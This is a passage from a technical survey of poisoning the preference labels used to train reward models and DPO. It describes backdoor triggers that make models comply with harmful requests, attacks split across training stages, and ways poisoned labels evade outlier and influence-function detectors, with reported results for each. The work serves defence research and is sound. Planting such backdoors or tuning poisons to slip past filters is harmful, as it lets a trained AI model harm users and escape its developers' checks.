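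The ranking is far from perfect when honest people disagree. For example, a dataset might have 30,000 pairs, each with a true score difference of 3, and 90 malicious labels that all favor the worse response. About 4.7% of the honest labels, or some 1,420, would also favor the worse response. If the first model has learned the differences correctly, all of these roughly 1,510 labels have the same loss, 3.05, so discarding 135 of them would remove about eight malicious labels and 127 honest ones.

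The filter does even worse if the attacker concentrates on pairs with small differences. A malicious label on a pair with a difference of 1 has a loss of only 1.31, so the filter first discards honest minority labels on pairs with larger differences. The first model also learns from the malicious labels, so those labels contradict it less as the attack becomes more effective.

**Meta-Sift** (Zeng et al., 2023) is designed to find a subset of the data that is safe to keep. It relies on the observation that a model trained on clean data predicts corrupted data badly. The method gives each example a weight, trains a model mainly on the heavily weighted examples, and measures how badly that model predicts the others. It then adjusts the weights to widen the gap in prediction error and repeats the process. The developer keeps the examples with the highest final weights. In classification, the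 worst-predicted examples are plausibly the corrupted ones. But preference data may contain two sincere groups with opposite tastes, and a model trained on the majority's labels will predict the minority's labels badly too. Meta-Sift could then separate the two groups instead of separating clean data from corrupted data.

**ALIBI** (Malek et al., 2021) keeps all the data and borrows from differential privacy, a set of techniques that limit how much any single record can affect a result. It represents each choice as two numbers, 1 for the chosen response and 0 for the other, and adds random noise to both. It then uses Bayes' rule to combine the noisy numbers with the model's current prediction into a probability that each response is the better one. The model trains on these probabilities, which ALIBI recomputes as the predictions change.

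The more noise the developer adds, the less any one label can do. The usual measure is a number ε. After the noise, no single recorded choice can shift the odds in favor of a response by more than a factor of e^ε. This also limits an attacker who reverses k labels:

$$P(\text{success with } k \text{ reversed labels}) \le e^{k\varepsilon}\, P(\text{success with none})$$

The guarantee weakens quickly as k grows. If the attacker's goal would come about by chance 1% of the time and ε is 0.5, the bound exceeds 100% at ten labels, so it no longer limits the attacker. To keep it below 100% for 90 labels, ε would have to be about 0.05. One label could then shift the odds by only 5%, so the model would learn almost nothing from an individual annotator, honest or not. ALIBI may do better in practice than its guarantee, which covers the worst case.

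Noise is a bigger problem when people already disagree. In a simpler scheme that reverses a fifth of all labels at random, an honest 73–27 split becomes about 64–36. The developer can correct for this on average, but needs more than three times as many labels to measure the preference as precisely as without the noise.

### What the defences achieved

| Domain | Spectral detection | Removal of high-loss labels | ALIBI |
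|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model safety (0.3% reversed) | No significant effect | No significant effect | No effect |
| Simulated robots | Little effect in most cases | Little effect in most cases | Clear effect on two robots, not on the third |
| Atari games | Weakest of the three, generally ineffective | Usually close to ALIBI | Most effective, but limited |
| Amazon recommendations (10% reversed) | Little effect | Little effect | Promotion falls from 100% to about 60%, demotion to about 40% |

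Wu and colleagues left Meta-Sift out of the language-model test because its repeated rounds of training were impractical for a model of that size. Their written results for the other domains compare only the three methods in the table.

ALIBI did best overall, but the attacker still succeeded about half the time in its best result. It had no effect in the language-model test, even though the attacker had reversed the smallest share of labels there. One possible explanation is that many of the safety pairs contain nearly identical responses, so a reward model can average over them, which cancels the noise but preserves what the malicious labels have in common. Wu and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it fits their account of why the dataset was so vulnerable.

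The results measure how often the attack succeeded after each defence, not how many malicious labels a filter found or how many honest ones it discarded. In the Amazon test, malicious labels making up 5% of the data were enough for the attack to succeed every time, so when 10% were malicious, a filter would have had to remove around half of them before the success rate fell at all. A filter with "little effect" may therefore have found a fair number of malicious labels, but fewer than the developer needed it to find.

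The language-model test was run only once, so small differences between defences are not meaningful. The defences' overall failure is less likely to be due to chance, because the attack remained almost completely successful against every defence, for both promotion and demotion.

### Tests with direct preference optimization

In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (2025), Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues looked for malicious labels in the data used to train the language model itself, because DPO has no separate reward model to inspect. They used three models with about 7 billion parameters each (Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, from 2023 and 2024) and 42,537 comparisons from Anthropic's harmlessness data. The attack was meant to make the model give harmful answers on many subjects, a broader goal than in Wu's safety test.

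Some attacks only reversed labels, while backdoor attacks also added a trigger phrase to the prompts. The backdoor attacks needed much less poisoned data. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama 2's answers to triggered prompts from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, the average rating was about 2.3 with 0.1% of the data poisoned. Poisoning 0.5%, or roughly 212 pairs, raised the average to 3.4 if the attacker had picked the pairs for their effect, but did not raise it if the pairs were random. At 4%, the averages were 4.2 for picked pairs and 3.4 for random ones.

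To make a model harmful in general by reversing labels alone, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to reverse about 25% of them, even with well-chosen pairs. This had the same effect as reversing 50% at random. They call the attack impractical in the real world. An attacker would need to control more than 10,000 labels in this dataset, compared with about 90 in Wu's. The two findings are compatible, because making one response win is a much smaller change to a model than making it harmful in general. The 25% figure therefore offers some reassurance about wholesale corruption through reversed labels, but none about an attacker who targets a single subject.

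Pathmanathan and colleagues tried to detect malicious pairs that made up 5% of the data. Spectral detection works only if the network represents poisoned examples differently from clean ones. Researchers had seen this separation in image classifiers, where the last layers amplify the trigger because it predicts the label so well. The language models showed no such separation, even when the backdoor clearly worked.

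A second method groups examples by their gradients, the change each example would make to the model. In earlier work on images, effective poisons formed small, isolated groups early in training. The researchers sorted the gradients from a Llama model into five or ten clusters after two, three and four passes through the data. Some clusters consisted mostly of malicious pairs, but each of those contained only one to five pairs, out of more than 2,000 malicious pairs, so removing them would have made no difference.

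Third, they removed the 10% of pairs with the highest loss from the data for a Mistral model. This missed most of the malicious pairs, whether the attacker had picked them at random or by either of two more careful methods. Removing pairs with unusually low loss instead caught about 60% of the malicious pairs picked by one of the careful methods, but did poorly on the rest.

The low-loss filter's detection rate of 60% is the best in this set of experiments. If it also removed a tenth of the data, it discarded about 4,250 pairs, of which about 1,280 were malicious and 2,970 (70%) were honest, giving a false-positive rate of about 7%. The developer would also have to know in advance whether to discard the low-loss or the high-loss pairs.

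### Malicious examples that look more normal than honest ones

Outlier detection assumes that bad data stand out, so it seems backwards that low loss can be a warning sign. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (October 2026), Wu, Hong and colleagues, a different group from the Wu and colleagues above, found a starker version of the same reversal. They studied attackers who publish training data that improve a model's test scores and also plant a backdoor. Their main experiments poison fine-tuning data, in which the model imitates a given answer with no pair to compare, so the results bear on preference labels only indirectly. But they report detection at a fixed false-positive rate, which few of the preference experiments do.

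They tested two filters. The first measures each prompt's perplexity, or how surprising it is to a language model (here GPT-2), on the theory that tampered prompts read oddly. The second is the high-loss filter, applied to the answers after two passes of training on the poisoned data. The table gives each filter's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned example gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

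| Task | Behavior the attacker wanted | Perplexity: AUROC | Perplexity: poisons caught at a 5% false-positive rate | Loss: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Choose the first option when the option letters stand in parentheses | 0.414 | 2.8% | 0.029 |
| Sentiment of short texts | Call texts about AI negative | 0.098 | 0% | 0.000 |
| Harmless but sensitive requests | Refuse requests on two health topics | 0.084 | 0% | 0.000 |

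A filter that picked examples at random would have caught 5% of the poisoned examples at this false-positive rate, so both did worse than chance. On two of the tasks, every poisoned example had a lower loss than every clean one, probably because the attacker asked for something simple and repetitive. A model quickly learns to label every text about AI as negative, whereas the clean answers differ from one another and are harder to predict.

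Wu, Hong and colleagues acknowledge that filtering in the opposite direction, by removing low-loss examples, might work. On their data it would have worked almost perfectly, but it has two problems as a general defence. First, a great many easy, honest examples also have low loss. The researchers compared equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples, but in the third task only 2% of the training data were poisoned. If a reversed filter caught all of those and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean examples, only about 29% of the examples it flagged would be poisoned. Second, an attacker who knew of the filter could vary the poisoned examples until their loss looked ordinary. Together, the high-loss and low-loss experiments suggest that where malicious data fall in the loss ranking depends on the attack and on how far training has gone.

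### A preference the model learned but seldom followed

The same October paper also tests poisoned preference pairs, where the attack succeeded much less often than in the paper's main experiments. Wu, Hong and colleagues trained two models with DPO on Anthropic's comparisons after poisoning 10% of the pairs. In each poisoned pair, the chosen response took a negative view of AI and the rejected one gave similar information without that view. They then asked the models new questions about AI. Pythia-2.8B, a small model from 2023, gave a negative view in 30% of its answers, up from 1% before the training. Qwen2.5-7B, from 2024, did so in 7%, also up from 1%. In the main experiments, poisoning between 2% and 10% of the fine-tuning data produced the attacker's behavior in at least 82% of cases.

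Both models did fit the poisoned pairs. Pythia gave the negative response a higher probability than its rival in 6.5% of the poisoned pairs before training and in 98.7% afterwards. For Qwen, the share rose from 1.3% to 99.6%. By a measure like the one in Wu's reward-model tests, which is based on whether the target outranks its rivals, this attack would be an almost complete success, at least on the pairs used in training.

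The researchers suggest that the gap arises because DPO compares the two responses in a pair. For example, a model might give the chosen response a probability of one in a million and the rejected one ten in a million. Training could raise the first to two in a million and lower the second to one in a million. This reverses the ranking to match the label, but in practice the model will write neither response, and the many other answers it could give may be largely unchanged.

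This experiment differed too much from the earlier ones for the 30% and 7% to correct their figures. The poisoned responses were written to show the target behavior, not made by reversing existing labels, and the models had to express an opinion unprompted on questions they hadn't seen. Each figure also comes from a single run. The comparison does show that a developer can learn little from a claim that poisoning 0.3% of labels is enough, or that 10% is barely enough, without knowing what the attacker wanted and how the researchers measured it.

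### Newer models, and poison at more than one stage

Most of the models in these experiments are old by the standards of 2026. The most recent ones are in a June 2026 study by Sanderson and colleagues, who tested Llama 3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3, released in 2025, on the same Anthropic harmlessness data. Newer models were no safer from backdoor attacks than older ones. When 1.5% of the DPO pairs were poisoned, the smallest Qwen3, with 1.7 billion parameters, complied with 92.8% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. When 2% were poisoned, it complied with all of them.

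They mainly study an attacker who also poisons the earlier fine-tuning stage. Poisoning only that stage left a backdoor that lay dormant after DPO on clean labels. The same small model then complied with none of the triggered requests, even when the attacker had poisoned 4% of the fine-tuning examples that teach refusal. Compliance reached 100% when the attacker poisoned 0.5% of those examples together with 1% of the preference pairs.

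The split attack uses fewer poisoned examples than the attack on DPO alone, although Sanderson and colleagues describe it as a better use of the same 1.5% budget. The totals differ because the split attack's two percentages refer to datasets of different sizes. The fine-tuning stage has 4,500 refusal examples, and 0.5% of them is about 22. If the preference data are the 42,537 comparisons that Pathmanathan and colleagues counted, 1% of them is about 425. The split attack then needs roughly 450 poisoned examples, compared with about 640 for the attack on DPO alone.

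Reversed labels had far less effect when training used a separate reward model and reinforcement learning. Poisoning 5% of the preference pairs had almost no effect by itself. Combined with poisoned fine-tuning data, it worked on the larger models but not on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, reported 93% after RLHF with 1% of labels reversed. The difference is again probably due to the goal, since their attacker promoted one response while Sanderson's wanted compliance with harmful requests in general.

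A share of malicious preference labels that a developer tested and found harmless may become harmful if someone else has tampered with the fine-tuning data. A filter that reduces malicious labels from 2% to 1% would help against an attack on the labels alone, but not against the combined attack.

Sanderson and colleagues measured attacks and did not test detectors. Their attack should be one of the easier ones to find, because every poisoned prompt ends with the same sentence and a count of repeated phrases might well expose it. Counting phrases wouldn't catch an attacker who only reverses labels. None of the experiments described here tested an outlier detector on preference pairs with a model released in 2025 or later. The richer internal representations of newer models might separate malicious labels better than those of a 2023 model did, but it is equally possible that they don't.

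### The missing disagreement

None of these experiments built in realistic context-dependent disagreement. In the robot and game tests, a simulator decided every label, so there was no disagreement before the attack. The Amazon labels come from comparing ratings, and customers surely differ in how generously they rate, but the experiment did not include customer identity as a variable. The safety and harmlessness data contain real human judgements, including any disagreement among them, but the researchers treated them all as clean. They did not record or simulate groups of annotators with different values, or instructions that changed between batches.

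Any detection rate from such a test is therefore likely to be too optimistic for real use. On the robot data, a detector that flags every label contradicting an accurate reward model's prediction would flag only malicious labels. On close calls between real texts, nearly everything it flagged would be an honest minority label. Several methods failed even on the simulated data, where honest disagreement could not have caused the errors, so there is little reason to expect them to work well elsewhere.

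An average false-positive rate also doesn't show whose honest labels are wrongly flagged. Even with a rate of 5%, if all the false positives fall on a group of sincere dissenters who supply 10% of the honest labels, that group loses half of its labels. The experiments above couldn't have revealed this because they had no such group.

The honest disagreement missing from these tests is also the kind that would best hide an attack. In 2024 Wang, Wu and colleagues introduced RankPoison, an attack that reversed labels so that a model trained with RLHF would write longer answers. Zhang and colleagues found that length and detail were among the most common causes of honest disagreement. Because some annotators prefer long answers, a few attackers who label the same way would not look unusual.

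A better experiment would use data that keep each annotator's labels separate, as the unmerged version of MultiPref does, on a subject where a minority sincerely dissents. The researchers would add malicious labels that imitate the minority's with varying accuracy, and report the false-positive rate for the minority separately. No detector can distinguish a perfect imitation from sincere dissent, for the reasons given in the vaccination example, but none of these studies measured how imperfect the imitation has to be before a detector starts to work.

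## Tracing suspect labels with a small trusted set

Outlier detectors compare labels only with one another, so their scores don't show which side of a disagreement the developer would endorse. A trusted set is a small collection of labels that the developer has checked and relies on, so it can serve as a standard for judging the others. In theory, some trusted ratings are necessary when attackers may be numerous. The practical problem is how to use a few hundred trusted labels to find suspect ones among many thousands of others, nearly all on pairs that the trusted expert never saw.

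### How an influence function scores a label

The direct method would be to retrain the reward model once for every training label, leaving that label out, and see whether the loss on the trusted set goes up or down. With 15,000 labels, that takes 15,000 training runs. An influence function estimates the same change from a single trained model. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, define the score of a training label d as

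$$I(d) = -\,\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(d;\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and ℓ is the Bradley-Terry loss on the one label. The gradient ∇ℓ gives the change in that loss for a small change in each parameter. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures how quickly that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. Multiplying ∇ℓ by the inverse of H gives the change in the parameters caused by giving the label more weight. The first term, the gradient of the total loss on the trusted set, converts that change into a change in trusted loss. A positive score means that giving the label more weight would make the model worse on the trusted set, so the label is suspect.

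A simple reward model might have one parameter, w, the number of points it awards for every extra 100 words. In each of its 100 training pairs, one response is 100 words longer than the other, and annotators chose the longer response in 73 pairs. Training gives w = log(73/27), or about 1. An expert then labels ten similar pairs and chooses the longer response in five.

Each training label for the longer response has a gradient of −0.27, and each label for the shorter one has a gradient of 0.73. The Hessian is 0.73 × 0.27, or 0.197. The trusted gradient is 5 × 0.73 − 5 × 0.27, or 2.3. The scores are therefore

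$$I(\text{longer}) = -\frac{2.3 \times (-0.27)}{0.197} \approx 3.2, \qquad I(\text{shorter}) = -\frac{2.3 \times 0.73}{0.197} \approx -8.5$$

Each label carries a hundredth of the weight, so removing one label that favors the longer response should lower the trusted loss by about 0.032. Refitting the model to the other 99 labels lowers the loss by the same amount, to two digits.

All 73 labels for the longer response get the same score. If an attacker gave three of them, the scores would not distinguish those three from the other 70. If the expert had chosen the longer response in nine pairs out of ten, the trusted gradient would be −1.7, and the 27 labels for the shorter response would become the suspect ones, with a score of 6.3 each. If the expert's choices had split 73–27, as the annotators' did, every label would score zero.

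### Shrinking the gradients

Min and colleagues used Llama-3-8B as their reward model and trained only an add-on with 42 million parameters. Even so, the Hessian would have nearly 1.8 quadrillion entries. An earlier method called DataInf avoids building it by approximating its inverse as an average of simple matrices, one for each training label. This reduces the whole calculation to dot products between gradients.

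Storing the gradients is still a problem, because each takes up 160 megabytes and 100,000 of them would take up 15.6 terabytes. Min's group shuffled the entries of each gradient, reversed the signs of a random selection, and added up the entries within 65,536 equal bins, which reduced each gradient to 256 kilobytes. Every gradient gets the same shuffle and the same sign reversals. Multiplying two compressed gradients therefore leaves the products of matching entries unchanged, while the products of different entries that share a bin have random signs and mostly cancel.

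For 100,000 labels, compression took 11.1 hours and computing the scores took another 92 seconds. DataInf took 28.8 hours because it can't store the gradients and has to compute them twice. Min and colleagues describe this as a 2.5-fold speedup, with almost no loss of accuracy. A developer who keeps the compressed gradients can also try a different trusted set by computing gradients only for the new set. Model size is not an absolute barrier, since *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) had already applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

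### Finding planted biases

To test detection, the researchers planted two biases in Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, using 15,000 training pairs for each. For length bias, they set a fifth of the labels to favor the longer response, which reversed 6.56% of all labels. For sycophancy bias (a preference for responses that flatter or agree with the user), they had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rate each response's sycophancy from 1 to 5. They then reversed the 4.17% of labels where the chosen response was less sycophantic than the other by less than 1.5 points.

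Both trusted sets came from Anthropic's held-out data. The "Concise" set contains the 2,629 of 6,121 pairs in which the original annotator chose the shorter response. The "Less Sycophantic" set contains the 171 of 1,071 pairs in which the annotator chose the response rated less sycophantic. So the trusted labels were ordinary crowdworkers' labels, and the researchers selected them knowing which bias they had planted.

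They compared influence functions with four other scores. Two of these, Mahalanobis distance and k-nearest neighbors, measure how far a training pair lies from the trusted pairs in the model's internal representation. The other two, confidence and entropy, use the reward model's certainty. The table's last column gives the share of honest labels that a detector wrongly flags when it catches 80% of the planted labels.

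| Detector | Length: AUROC | Length: honest labels flagged | Sycophancy: AUROC | Sycophancy: honest labels flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.800 | 34% | 0.711 | 51% |
| Confidence | 0.616 | 64% | 0.585 | 70% |
| Entropy | 0.589 | 67% | 0.533 | 72% |
| k-nearest neighbors | 0.582 | 70% | 0.533 | 77% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.576 | 72% | 0.560 | 76% |

Influence functions also beat GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which judged the pairs directly. The margin over GPT-4o was 5.3% on length and 14.8% on sycophancy, at equal false-positive rates.

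This clearly outperforms the alternatives, but it still leaves a developer with many labels to review. Catching 80% of the 984 length flips (about 790) also flags about 4,700 honest labels, so only one in seven flagged labels is planted. For sycophancy, the figure is about one in 16.

Another weakness of the length result is that every planted label favored the longer response, so a rule that flags all such labels would catch every one. The reported figures imply that between 57% and 67% of the original labels favored the longer response, which would give this rule an AUROC of roughly 0.64 to 0.70, higher than any of the four baselines. Influence functions still do better than this rule, so they must detect something besides length.

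Min and colleagues also searched the original data, without planting any flipped labels. Four people, two of them authors, judged the 100 most suspicious labels and 100 random ones without seeing the recorded choice. They disagreed with 47 of the suspicious labels and 13 of the random ones when the Concise set was used, and with 55 and 33 when the Less Sycophantic set was used. The paper calls the labels they disagreed with mislabeled. Some clearly were, such as a choice of the less accurate answer about how long it takes to get US citizenship, but a disagreement rate of 33% on random labels suggests that the reviewers' taste also affected their judgments. The reviewers agreed with 38 of the 100 labels that the length detector ranked as most harmful.

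When the researchers reversed the most suspicious 9.84% of labels in the length experiment and retrained the model, its accuracy on the Concise set rose from 49.9% to 64.1%. This gain was to be expected, since they had used the Concise set to choose which labels to reverse. Accuracy on the other held-out pairs, where the annotator had chosen the longer response, fell from 44.9% to 38.1%. Across both groups, weighted by size, accuracy rose from about 47% to 49%. Guessing would get 50%, so these figures are poor evidence that the retrained model was better in general.

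### Whose view the trusted set encodes

Replacing the Concise set with its opposite, the 3,492 pairs in which the annotator chose the longer response, cut the AUROC for length bias to 0.202. With this set, the detector ranked a planted label as less suspicious than an honest one about 80% of the time. The change of trusted set reversed the detector's ranking even though both sets consist of real people's judgements of helpfulness.

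Influence scores thus have the same limit as the organiser's ratings discussed earlier. In the vaccination example, if the trusted set favors giving information, votes for withholding it get a positive score whether they are sincere or malicious.

Whoever picks the trusted examples decides which opinions count as damage. A small team at the developer may not notice that its members all like short answers or all approve of the same refusals. To counter this, people with different views could build separate trusted sets and compare the resulting rankings, which takes little extra computation if the gradients are stored. A label that ranks as harmful under every set, such as a vote for garbled text, is hard to defend as a matter of taste. But this comparison would miss an attacker who imitates a sincere faction, because the false labels would rank as helpful under that faction's own set.

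### How many subjects a trusted set can cover

Min and colleagues found that about 50 trusted pairs were enough for good detection. Adding more helped little beyond 50 pairs for length bias and 100 for sycophancy. This is encouraging, but all 50 pairs addressed one known bias that was present throughout the dataset, whereas a targeted attack might affect only a handful of prompts.

Suppose we add to the one-parameter model a second parameter that affects only vaccination pairs. If the trusted set has no such pairs, the trusted loss doesn't depend on that parameter, and every vaccination label whose gradient involves only that parameter scores zero. A real network shares parameters between subjects, so these labels would get nonzero scores, but the scores would mostly reflect other properties of the responses, such as length.

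Having only a few trusted pairs on a subject may be worse than having none, because one unusual choice by the expert can change which votes look suspect. In the vaccination example, 74% of recorded votes favor giving information, and a model that fits them gets a trusted gradient of −0.26 each time the expert chooses information and 0.74 each time the expert chooses withholding it. If the trusted set has three vaccination pairs and the expert chooses information in all three, the total is −0.78, and votes for withholding become suspect. If the expert chooses withholding just once, the total is 0.22, and the majority's votes become suspect. An expert who chooses information 90% of the time, as the majority does, has a 27% chance of choosing withholding at least once in three pairs. With 50 pairs, the expert would have to choose withholding at least 14 times to reverse the sign, which has a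 probability of about 0.03%.

Fifty pairs on each of 200 subjects would require 10,000 expert labels, which is no longer a small set. The developer would also need to score each subject separately, because the formula sums the loss over the whole set and 50 vaccination pairs would have little effect among 10,000. Using trusted pairs from another source would reduce the labeling but may make detection less accurate. When Min and colleagues used 145 pairs from HelpSteer2 to search Anthropic's data for length bias, the AUROC fell from 0.800 to 0.620.

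By the same arithmetic, one false label among three trusted vaccination pairs is enough to make the search flag the honest majority, so an attacker gains far more from labeling trusted pairs than ordinary ones. A developer who buys the trusted labels from the firm that supplies the rest runs this risk. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for methods that trace a model's behavior to its training data, reports a related problem. Detection of unsafe training examples became much worse when the reference set used a model's own unsafe responses as targets instead of the benchmark's validation labels.

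### Guiding an annotator toward an expert's strategy

A trusted set can also be used to correct annotators rather than discard their labels. Min and colleagues simulated this with HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people scored each response for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A simulated expert, Alice, weights the four scores by 1.04, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33 and prefers the response with the higher total. In one version, a simulated novice, Bob, uses weights of 1.1, 1, 3.1 and 3 instead. If one response scores a point higher on correctness and the other a point higher on verbosity, with the other scores equal, Alice prefers the first by 1.37 and Bob prefers the second by 1.9.

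Bob labels 8,218 pairs and Alice, the trusted labeler, labels 432. At first they agree on about 73% of labels. The method trains a reward model on Bob's labels and scores each label by its influence on Alice's set. It then splits Bob's labels at the median score into a helpful half and a harmful half. A linear classifier finds the weights that best separate the two halves, and Bob adopts those weights. Averaged over five versions of Bob, agreement with Alice rose by 15.8% and the reward model's accuracy by 2.2%. About 50 of Alice's labels were enough. Replacing influence scores with Mahalanobis distance or nearest neighbors made Bob's labeling worse.

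Bob is unusually easy to teach because he perceives correctness and verbosity exactly as Alice does, errs only in how he weighs them, and changes his weights when told to. Min and colleagues say that real novices and experts may score the same quality differently, and that people are unlikely to revise their habits from thousands of influence scores. When preferences have no right answer, the procedure also teaches annotators to agree, so the data doesn't record their disagreement. A malicious annotator who received such feedback would learn which false labels the developer can detect.

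### Tracing a fault in a production dataset

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) found a fault that nobody had planted in the 378,341 preference pairs used to train OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. GPT-4o, rather than human annotators, had graded the responses in those pairs. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter version sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. It did so in 7.6% of responses to 120 such prompts, while before DPO it almost never did.

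Xiao and Aranguri's method uses the model's internal activations instead of gradients. For each preference pair, it subtracts the average activation for the rejected response from that for the chosen one. It also takes 150 prompts that trigger the unwanted behavior and, for each, subtracts the average activation for a harmless response from that for a harmful one. It then ranks the preference pairs by how closely the direction of their difference matches that of the average over the 150 prompts. In most of the top-ranked pairs, the request was harmful, the chosen response complied, and the rejected one refused. Xiao and Aranguri then removed or reversed the top-ranked pairs and retrained the model, which directly tests whether those pairs caused the behavior.

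| Ranking method | Harmful responses after removing 3,000 pairs | After removing 30,000 | After reversing 30,000 | Cost of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 5.1% | 2.9% | 1.7% | $30 |
| Gradients (a method called LESS) | 3.8% | 5.8% | 2.5% | $320 |
| Language model rating toxicity | 3.5% | 3.6% | 3.7% | $500 |
| Random choice | 6.8% | 6.7% | 5.0% | |

Of the three methods, activations did best on large interventions and worst on the smallest. Reversing 30,000 random labels also reduced the behavior by a third, so part of the effect in that column doesn't depend on finding the right pairs. Reversal also lowered accuracy on a test of school mathematics from 72.5% to about 68%. The best result came from judging sources instead of single pairs. Twenty language models had written the responses, and removing every pair whose chosen response came from the four most suspect models cut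 harmful responses to as little as 1.2%. A developer could add up scores by annotator in the same way, though this would also single out people whose honest views differ from the trusted set.

The 150 reference prompts have the same limitation as the Concise set, because Xiao and Aranguri built them after they knew what to look for. They had first noticed the behavior without such a set, by taking random user prompts, recording how the model's answers changed during DPO, and grouping prompts and training pairs that moved in similar directions. One group contained harmful requests that the model had begun to grant. Most other groups showed harmless changes, such as putting titles in bold. A person still had to read the groups and decide which change was bad, and a random sample might miss an attack on a few vaccination prompts.

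### How reliable the scores are

Other tests of influence functions have gone badly. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) hid 20 harmful examples in fine-tuning data and tested whether DataInf could trace a harmful answer back to them. With Llama 2, it succeeded 92.5% of the time when half of the data were harmful, but only 7.3% of the time when 8% were. Matching internal representations succeeded 97.7% of the time. They attribute the failures of influence functions to errors in approximating the Hessian, incomplete convergence, and the fact that parameter changes need not change behavior. Their harmful examples had distinctive text, which makes matching easy, so the comparison doesn't transfer directly to reversed labels. The results still suggest that the success with 4% to 7% planted labels may not extend to the 0.3% that sufficed in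 the strongest reward-model attack. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) found the approach promising on one small preference dataset, but reported that a version that saves computation by omitting the Hessian may be worse at finding harmful examples.

Preference pairs that look helpful when measured against a trusted set aren't always good training data either. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) divided 5,000 preference pairs into thirds by their influence on 3,000 validation pairs, then continued DPO on each third. The third that looked most harmful did make two small models worse on new pairs. The third that looked most helpful improved them at first but then led to overfitting, and the middle third worked best. The researchers attribute this to annotators' subjectivity, which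 makes any validation set an imperfect guide. They also found that a pair can help one model and harm another, so a list of suspect labels from one reward model may not be valid for another.

An attacker can also exploit the approximation. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) shows that ordinary influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removing examples when a model has at least about as many parameters as training examples, as any large reward model does. The paper also presents simple poisoning attacks that would escape detectors based on the ordinary scores but not those based on the paper's corrected scores.

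## Training methods that limit harm without naming a culprit

A developer who can't tell which labels are malicious can still limit their effect on training. Majority voting, ALIBI's added noise and the removal of high-loss labels all do this. Other methods change the training loss. Each of them assumes something about how labels go wrong, and an attacker can look for a pattern of false labels that violates the assumption.

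Here z is the score that the model in training gives the recorded winner minus the score it gives the recorded loser. The ordinary loss on a label is ℓ(z) = −log σ(z), and reversing the label would change the loss to ℓ(−z).

### Every label has the same chance of being wrong

The simplest assumption is that each label is reversed with the same probability ε, independently of everything else. For this case, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proposed a corrected loss known as rDPO:

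$$\ell_{\text{rDPO}}(z) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}, \qquad 0 \le \varepsilon < \tfrac12$$

An honest label is flipped with probability ε and otherwise unchanged. If we average the corrected loss over these two cases, the ℓ(−z) terms cancel and the rest add up to ℓ(z), the loss on the honest label. With enough data, training with the corrected loss therefore has the same objective as training on clean labels.

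Since ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z, the corrected loss can also be written as

$$\ell_{\text{rDPO}}(z) = \ell(z) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,z$$

So the correction gives every label a constant extra push in its own direction. An honest 73–27 split corresponds to a score difference of 1. Random flips of 20% turn it into 64–36, and ordinary training then fits a difference of 0.57. The correction adds 0.33 to each label's push. At a difference of 1, each label for the better response then pushes with a force of 0.60, and each label for the worse one with 1.06. With a 64–36 split, the total forces balance, so training settles at the honest difference of 1.

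rDPO's extra push never fades, even when the model already agrees with the label. If a pair has only one label and no similar pairs with opposing labels counter it, the loss keeps falling as the score difference grows. Chowdhury and colleagues compare rDPO with cDPO, a practitioners' heuristic that treats each label as right with probability 1 − ε and wrong with probability ε. For a single label, cDPO's loss is lowest at a difference of log((1 − ε)/ε), or 1.39 when ε is 0.2.

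Chowdhury and colleagues proved a bound on how far the trained model falls short of the best one. In their experiments with Llama 2, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses to the ones annotators had chosen significantly more often with rDPO than with DPO or cDPO. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) tested rDPO independently in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, using 160,000 comparisons from Reddit with 30% reversed at random. They measured how far each trained model's choices among 100 candidate responses departed from those of a model trained on the clean labels, with 0 meaning no departure. Over ten repetitions, the average was 0.041 for DPO and 0.010 for rDPO, which had been given the true flip rate.

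A targeted attack violates the assumption. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 labels, of which 100 concern vaccination, and honest annotators choose the informative response over a refusal in all 100. An attacker reverses 60 of them. The overall flip rate is only 0.6%, but the vaccination labels now favor refusal 60 to 40. Ordinary training scores the refusal 0.41 higher. Training with the corrected loss at ε = 0.006 gives an estimate that 39.9% of honest annotators prefer the informative response, slightly below the recorded 40%, so the correction makes the error marginally worse.

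Undoing the damage would require a flip rate of 60% on this subject and zero elsewhere, but the method uses one rate for all subjects, and that rate must be below one half. A developer who could set a separate rate for each subject would still need to know that the 60 votes were false, which can't be determined from the labels alone.

### A few labels are badly wrong

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, drop the assumption of a uniform rate. They assume instead that most labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and a small number depart from it for any reason, including malice. Their method, R³M, gives each label i a correction term δᵢ, which stands for whatever pushed that annotator's choice away from the shared reward. It then minimises the average over labels of

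$$-\log \sigma(z_i + \delta_i) + \lambda\,|\delta_i|$$

Without the penalty λ, the method could explain away every label by making its correction enormous. With the penalty, most corrections can stay at exactly zero. Training alternates between two steps:

1. With the reward model fixed, each label in the current batch gets the correction

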